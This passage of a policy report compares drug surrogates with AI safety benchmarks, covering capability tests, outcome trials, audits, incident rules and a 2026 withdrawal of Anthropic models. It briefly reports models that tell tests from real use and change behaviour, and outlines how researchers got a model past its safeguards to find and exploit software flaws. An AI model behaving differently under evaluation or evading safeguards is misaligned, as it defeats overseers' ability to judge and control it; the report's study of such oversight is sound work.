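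They do not consider the obstacles permanent. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs only after they were on sale. From 1938, companies had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked. Methods of testing drugs improved over the same period.

### How approval power produces evidence

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the policy research group AI Now Institute, takes a more favourable view of the FDA's record. Its main point is that companies carry out the studies the FDA wants because they can't sell a drug without the agency's permission. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the project, argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies don't need similar permission, and fines are small enough for the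 largest of them to treat as a running cost. The institute doesn't say whether AI needs a new agency.

The diabetes drugs support this argument. When the FDA demanded cardiovascular safety data from 2008, companies ran trials they would probably have skipped otherwise, and one of those trials showed that empagliflozin prevents deaths. But some important evidence did not come from the FDA's power over approval. A government research institute paid for the trial that exposed the dangers of encainide and flecainide, and Nissen and Wolski could study rosiglitazone because its maker had to post trial results online. A regulator also tends to get only the evidence it thinks to request, and in 1999 the FDA did not ask for a large trial of rosiglitazone's effect on the heart.

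The institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. With aducanumab, hospitals and insurers did some of the regulator's work by refusing to use the drug or pay for it. The institute calls such groups a second line of defence and says AI has few equivalents. The person affected by an AI system, such as a job applicant, often doesn't choose it and may not know about it.

It also recommends judging safety and effectiveness together. Patients may accept a dangerous cancer drug if it extends their lives, but not a dangerous cold remedy. Tests of dangerous capabilities address only the risks of an AI model, so even a perfect test could not show whether the model's benefits justified releasing it.

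The institute also criticises the FDA because companies pay fees that fund its reviews, staff move between the agency and the industry, and costly requirements protect large firms from competition. An AI regulator could easily develop the same problems. On surrogates, though, the institute's account makes AI look worse than medicine, because hardly anybody has to count outcomes for AI. Somebody had to count what happened to patients, and that is how researchers discovered that some drug surrogates were misleading.

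### Ruling out danger instead of showing benefit

Drug companies use surrogates to show that a drug helps, whereas AI companies have mostly used capability tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous. A score that is too high therefore makes a drug look more helpful than it is, but makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

| Measure | What the company hopes to show | Result if the score is too high |
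|---|---|---|
| Effect on a drug surrogate | The drug helps patients | Patients take a drug that doesn't help them |
| Score on a capability test | The model lacks a dangerous skill | The company adds safeguards it didn't need |
| Refusal rate | The safeguards work | People get harmful help that the company thought it had blocked |

The trials in biology and medicine suggest that exam questions often exaggerate what a beginner could do with a model. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this errs on the side of caution. Luca Righetti, who later helped to lead the Active Site trial, described the pattern in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). A model that fails a test is probably safe, but one that passes may not be dangerous. The warning from drugs is therefore considerably weaker for AI as long as models fail these tests.

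*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind treating a model's failure on a capability test as evidence of safety. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will notice weaker versions of a dangerous capability before the full one appears. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. No molecule can do this, so the warning from drugs applies more strongly to AI.

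Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* explains that high scores on biology benchmarks don't prove that models are dangerous, but once models start to pass, developers need another way to prove that they aren't. Righetti worried in 2024 that models might match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026, and that decision-makers might still find the evidence too weak to justify costly precautions.

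Models have since passed many of these tests. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.22. The model also exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable ability on both of the company's long virology tasks. Anthropic is unsure whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and "conservatively" treats it as if it could.

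The company then has to rely on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable's extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Refusal rates and similar scores therefore matter more than before. If they overstate how well the safeguards work, the error is in the dangerous direction, as it is when a surrogate overstates a drug's benefit. So the comparison with drugs has become closer as models have improved.

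### What replaces the tests that models pass

Anthropic still tries to rule out the more serious possibility that a model could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Automated tests do little to show whether a model has this capability. On the prediction task in one test, Mythos 5.1 beat 90 percent of the 57 human participants, but Anthropic considers the test only an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for the real capability. It plans to drop another automated test because it increasingly doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether the model's designs would work.

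Anthropic concluded that the model falls short, mainly because experts who worked with it found few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Expert judgment covers much more than an exam can, but it is hard to check. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four.

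*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold. But it notes that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no third-party check of it. It also estimates that people had two to ten times as many resources as the model on one automated test. If so, the model's score may be too low, which matters because only a low score would offer real reassurance.

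When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to give "affirmative evidence of safety". A model that passes an inconclusive test can go on sale under the first rule, but under the second its developer has to find better evidence or wait. Drug companies have worked under a version of the second rule since 1938.

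### Catastrophes are too rare and too serious for outcome trials

Kaur calculated how much a clean result on a safety benchmark should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at a rate p, which is too high, or at half that rate, which is acceptable. If it gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts, the odds that the true rate is p are multiplied by

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

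The table shows how quickly this evidence weakens as harmful answers become rarer. The middle column is for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 46,049 |
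| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

As the top row shows, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence if harm is fairly common, and Kaur objects to critics who call such tests almost worthless. But the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, far too few for the rarer harms in the bottom rows. Real benchmarks also contain many variations on the same prompt, so they provide less evidence than their size implies. And all these figures apply to the prompts in the test, so a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use unless there is some reason to think that real requests are similar.

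Skilled testers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of testers gets harmful answers from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team gets no harmful answers from a model, the odds that it is dangerous fall ninefold. The same drop would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. This calculation requires the testers to know their success rate against both kinds of model, and few companies report one even for models known to be dangerous.

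A harmful answer is still several steps from a catastrophe, and nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes. Causing one deliberately would be unethical, and waiting for one teaches very little. After ten years without one, researchers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 26 percent, even if the models and their users had never changed. Safe tests also can't fully reproduce dangerous settings, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives classified computer networks as an example.

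The disasters that shaped drug regulation were terrible but limited, so lawmakers could learn from each one and apply the lesson. More than a hundred people died from a poisonous medicine before the 1938 law, and birth defects caused by thalidomide led to the 1962 law. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this gradual approach to regulation may fail for AI, because the worst events could leave conditions that are hard to escape.

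Because catastrophes are rare, nobody can validate benchmark scores against them, so the warning about relying on these scores is stronger. Their rarity also rules out medicine's usual remedy, a larger trial. The best available substitute is to test each step that leads towards the harm, as uplift studies do, and to state which steps remain guesses.

### One model has many uses

HbA1c is a validated surrogate for one kind of benefit in one disease, but the same AI model may write software, advise patients and mark essays. A benchmark that predicts how useful the model is to programmers may not predict at all how useful it is to patients.

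According to Schultzberg, the risk that a score misleads depends on the kind of change a company makes, the test it uses and the result it cares about. A company with ten uses for a model and three kinds of change would therefore need up to 30 sets of records.

This strengthens the warning, but less than it might seem, because models that are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. That is why Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one index. A high score in chemistry is therefore some evidence of ability in biology, but much weaker evidence of what patients, customers or criminals will do with that ability.

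The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style review best suits particular applications of AI. A regulator could ask whether a system that reads X-rays finds tumours, and a hospital could supply the answer. But a regulator could not list all the uses of a general model in advance, and the companies that make such models rarely make claims specific enough to test. The institute suggests borrowing from financial regulation for these models, because financial regulators try to anticipate crises that spread through the whole financial system. That approach has failed too; for example, Carpenter and Ezell recall that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

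## What rules would make AI benchmarks safer to rely on?

A government could borrow some of the safeguards that drug regulators use with surrogates without creating a complete FDA for AI. It could accept a test for one purpose at a time, set an expiry date for that acceptance, require an outcome study at release, audit decisions, and withdraw a model when evidence counts against it. These rules would limit how long a company could rely on a bad benchmark, though they would not make the benchmark any better at predicting harm.

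### What the law requires now

Existing rules mostly require companies to test and report, but don't set a passing score. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that signing it is voluntary. The safety duties are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

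The newest US federal rules come from an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
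| Testing | Test before release and report the results to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No reporting duty |
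| Stopping a release | The company promises to hold back or withdraw a model with unacceptable risks | No power to block a release | No licensing requirement |

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York has also passed laws on frontier models. The state laws may not last, however, because a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026).

The US framework is hard to judge because the government has kept it secret. The government finalised the text in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

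### Accept a test for one purpose at a time

The FDA accepts a surrogate such as HbA1c only as evidence of particular benefits. An AI regulator could likewise list the risk, kind of model and decision that each test can be used for. One entry might allow a company to release a chatbot without extra biology safeguards if the chatbot scores below a set level on a virology exam. The same score would not count for a model that can search the scientific literature, or as evidence of how much the chatbot helps trained virologists.

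Raman and colleagues designed a form that would supply much of this information. The people who build a benchmark fill in a "BenchmarkCard" that describes who wrote the questions, whether the model gets all the facts at once, and what counts as success. Anyone who wants to use the score then marks which of these conditions hold in their setting. Raman and colleagues filled in a card for the medical benchmark on which models diagnosed 95 percent of cases correctly. When members of the public used the models, four of the five conditions failed and the fifth held only partly. A hospital could therefore have learned from the card not to rely on the 95 percent, although nobody has yet studied whether such cards change decisions.

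Under a related requirement in the EU code, a company must tell the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

The classified test in the US order is the closest thing to a regulator accepting a test for a named risk. It covers only hacking, and its result determines only whether a model falls under the framework. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models for it, but also keeps outside researchers from finding mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, act as independent assessors.

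The main difficulty with any official list of benchmarks is keeping it current. Qualifying bone density as a surrogate took 12 years, but a benchmark can become too easy for new models within months. A regulator could keep up only by listing a few tests for the gravest risks and leaving the rest to companies and their customers. Even then, because no outcome data exist for weapons skills, the regulator would have to rely largely on judgment about what a low score rules out.

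### Start the outcome study before release

In his post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes an AI counterpart to the confirmatory trials that the FDA can require companies to start before approval. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and researchers would run randomised trials perhaps twice a year, often with several models at once, to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do.

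There isn't time to run a trial of every model, so Righetti doesn't ask for one. Companies usually plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out during that time. The preparation took much longer, with four people working on the study for more than a year to design tasks, get ethical approval and recruit beginners.

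Money is a smaller problem. The trial cost $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A benchmark is cheap to rerun on a new model, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts. Righetti suggests that companies could pool contributions, or that government AI safety institutes could run the trials. He thinks people who can organise trials are the scarcest resource.

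The trials would have to be bigger, though, because reliably detecting a doubling of beginners' success rate would take about 850 people. At Active Site's cost per participant, that would be about $10.6 million, but the real figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Leading AI companies could easily afford that twice a year, but finding laboratory space and volunteers might be harder.

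The most serious objection is that evidence about a benchmark would build up too slowly. Two trials a year would give ten results in five years, less than half as many trials as in the analysis of amyloid as a surrogate. Testing several models in each trial would help, but every extra model needs its own large group of participants. Developers would also change how they build models over those five years, so the early results might no longer apply. For a long time, then, such trials would be better at showing that a benchmark is bad than at validating one.

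Righetti requires that the company be able to reverse the release, at least partly, and that the risk be tolerable for the months until the next result. He also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Other risks will need different trials. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new.

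### Let acceptance expire

An accelerated approval has no expiry date, which helped Makena stay on sale long after its confirmatory trial failed. A regulator could instead let its acceptance of an AI test expire after, say, nine months unless new evidence supported the test. Acceptance would end sooner if developers adopted a new training method or a trial contradicted the test.

The EU code requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and also if new developments cast serious doubt on whether their test results apply outside the test. A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, but knowledge about a test can change while the model stays the same. In that case, the company must update its report only if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier assessment was wrong, and the company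 is the first to judge whether it does.

Expiry dates for tests could easily do harm. A hospital might lose a useful model because a regulator was late with the paperwork, or officials might renew every test automatically to avoid this. The first problem is manageable if the test expires but the model stays available. The company would then have to produce other evidence, or add the safeguards it would have needed if the model had failed. Automatic renewal is harder to prevent. Requiring each renewal to cite a new study would help, but only if someone pays for the studies.

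### Audit some decisions at random

Drug regulators inspect some of the hospitals that take part in a trial and compare patients' records with what the company reported. A company that releases many small changes can do something similar by running experiments on a random sample of the changes that passed its test, as Schultzberg recommends for customer-support software. Major releases are too rare for this. If a company makes ten a year, one of them bad, and auditors pick two at random, they have a one-in-five chance of examining the bad one. Outsiders should check every major release and save random audits for the smaller updates that follow.

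Auditors can also sample individual answers within a test. The EU code requires a company to give the AI Office at least five random examples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the company marked 10 percent of the answers wrongly, five examples would have only a 41 percent chance of including an error, while 50 would have a chance of more than 99 percent. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and probably should routinely.

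Auditors need to try things the company did not, because checking the marking doesn't show whether the test predicts harm. The code says companies should give independent evaluators free access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish what they find. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue more broadly that limits on developing and releasing advanced models can be verified and independently audited.

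Random audits work well for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice. Catastrophic misuse is too rare for a random sample to catch, so auditors have to search for it deliberately.

### Report incidents and withdraw models

Doctors report suspected side effects to the FDA after a drug goes on sale. Under the EU code, companies do the reporting, and the deadline runs from the day they learn that their model was involved:

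- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The company then updates its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) complains that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. A more basic problem is that the company may never learn of the worst incidents. A patient has good reason to report a side effect, but a criminal who got help from a model will keep quiet about it. A small number of reports would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

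A company can act on a report if it hosts the model, which means running it on computers the company controls and giving customers access over the internet. It can add a filter, limit who has access or switch the model off. It loses these options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model privately, train away its safeguards and pass on copies. A drug recall also misses some pills already sold, but those eventually run out. Published weights can be copied forever, so a trial that finds harm after release comes too late to withdraw them. A company therefore needs much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before hosting a model, and the EU code suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible safeguard.

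### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The department has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chip-making equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

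The evidence concerned a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the method gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

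Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and both models returned on 1 July, Mythos only for selected organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as a condition of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company fails to do so.

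This episode shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it is a poor example of how to decide when to do so. The government withdrew the model because of one way around its safeguards, and there was no public standard for how serious such a method must be to justify withdrawal. The 99 percent figure, which was part of the case for bringing the model back, is also a proxy, because it covers a known method and attackers will look for others.

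Anthropic objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for grading these methods. The draft scale grades a method by how much new ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would make decisions more consistent, but someone would still have to check whether high grades correspond to real attacks.

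The strongest objection to a power of withdrawal is that officials may abuse it. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and did not need to. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched the model widely only after officials agreed. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but recommends that Congress make the power temporary and require public disclosure and court review. This seems the right compromise, because a government may have to act before it has good evidence but can still be required to produce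 it afterwards.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a hosted model in January, and the risk is that it will help beginners do a dangerous kind of laboratory work. The regulator will tolerate an increase of up to 5 percentage points in beginners' success rate before it requires extra safeguards. It accepts an exam as evidence for this decision if the model scores below 30 percent. The model scores 22 percent, so the company can release it without the safeguards, on four conditions:

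- The company keeps the weights private.
- A trial with 425 beginners in each group has begun and will report in July.
- The company has already built and tested a filter for dangerous biology questions.
- Acceptance of the exam ends in September unless the trial supports it.

The regulator also decides in January how it will respond to each possible result. The table covers the case in which 28 of the 425 people without AI, or 6.6 percent, succeed.

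| Successes with AI, out of 425 | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 (−2.9 to 3.9) | The interval is entirely below 5, so the regulator renews the exam |
| 37 | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) | The interval includes both 0 and 5, so the company switches on the filter while the trial recruits more people |
| 60 | 7.5 (3.5 to 11.6) | The interval is above 0 and includes increases over 5, so the company switches on the filter and the regulator stops accepting the exam |

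In July the trial finds 60 successes, and the company switches on the filter the same day. By then it has released two newer models, which scored 25 and 28 percent on the exam. The trial did not include them, but the company has no other evidence that they are safe, so it has to add the filter to them too. So a slow trial can still be useful when models change quickly. The regulator should not simply lower the exam's limit to 20 percent, because one trial can't show at what score the danger begins.

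The model was available without the filter for six months. If two people a year attempt this kind of attack and the trial's success rates apply to them, the expected number of extra successes in that time is 0.075, or about a one-in-thirteen chance of one. If 200 people a year attempt it, the expected number is 7.5. The January decision looks defensible if two people a year try and reckless if 200 do, and the regulator would have had to guess which number was closer to the truth.

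If the company had published the weights in January, it could have responded to the July result by withholding the weights of its next model, but it could not have added the filter to the copies people had already downloaded.
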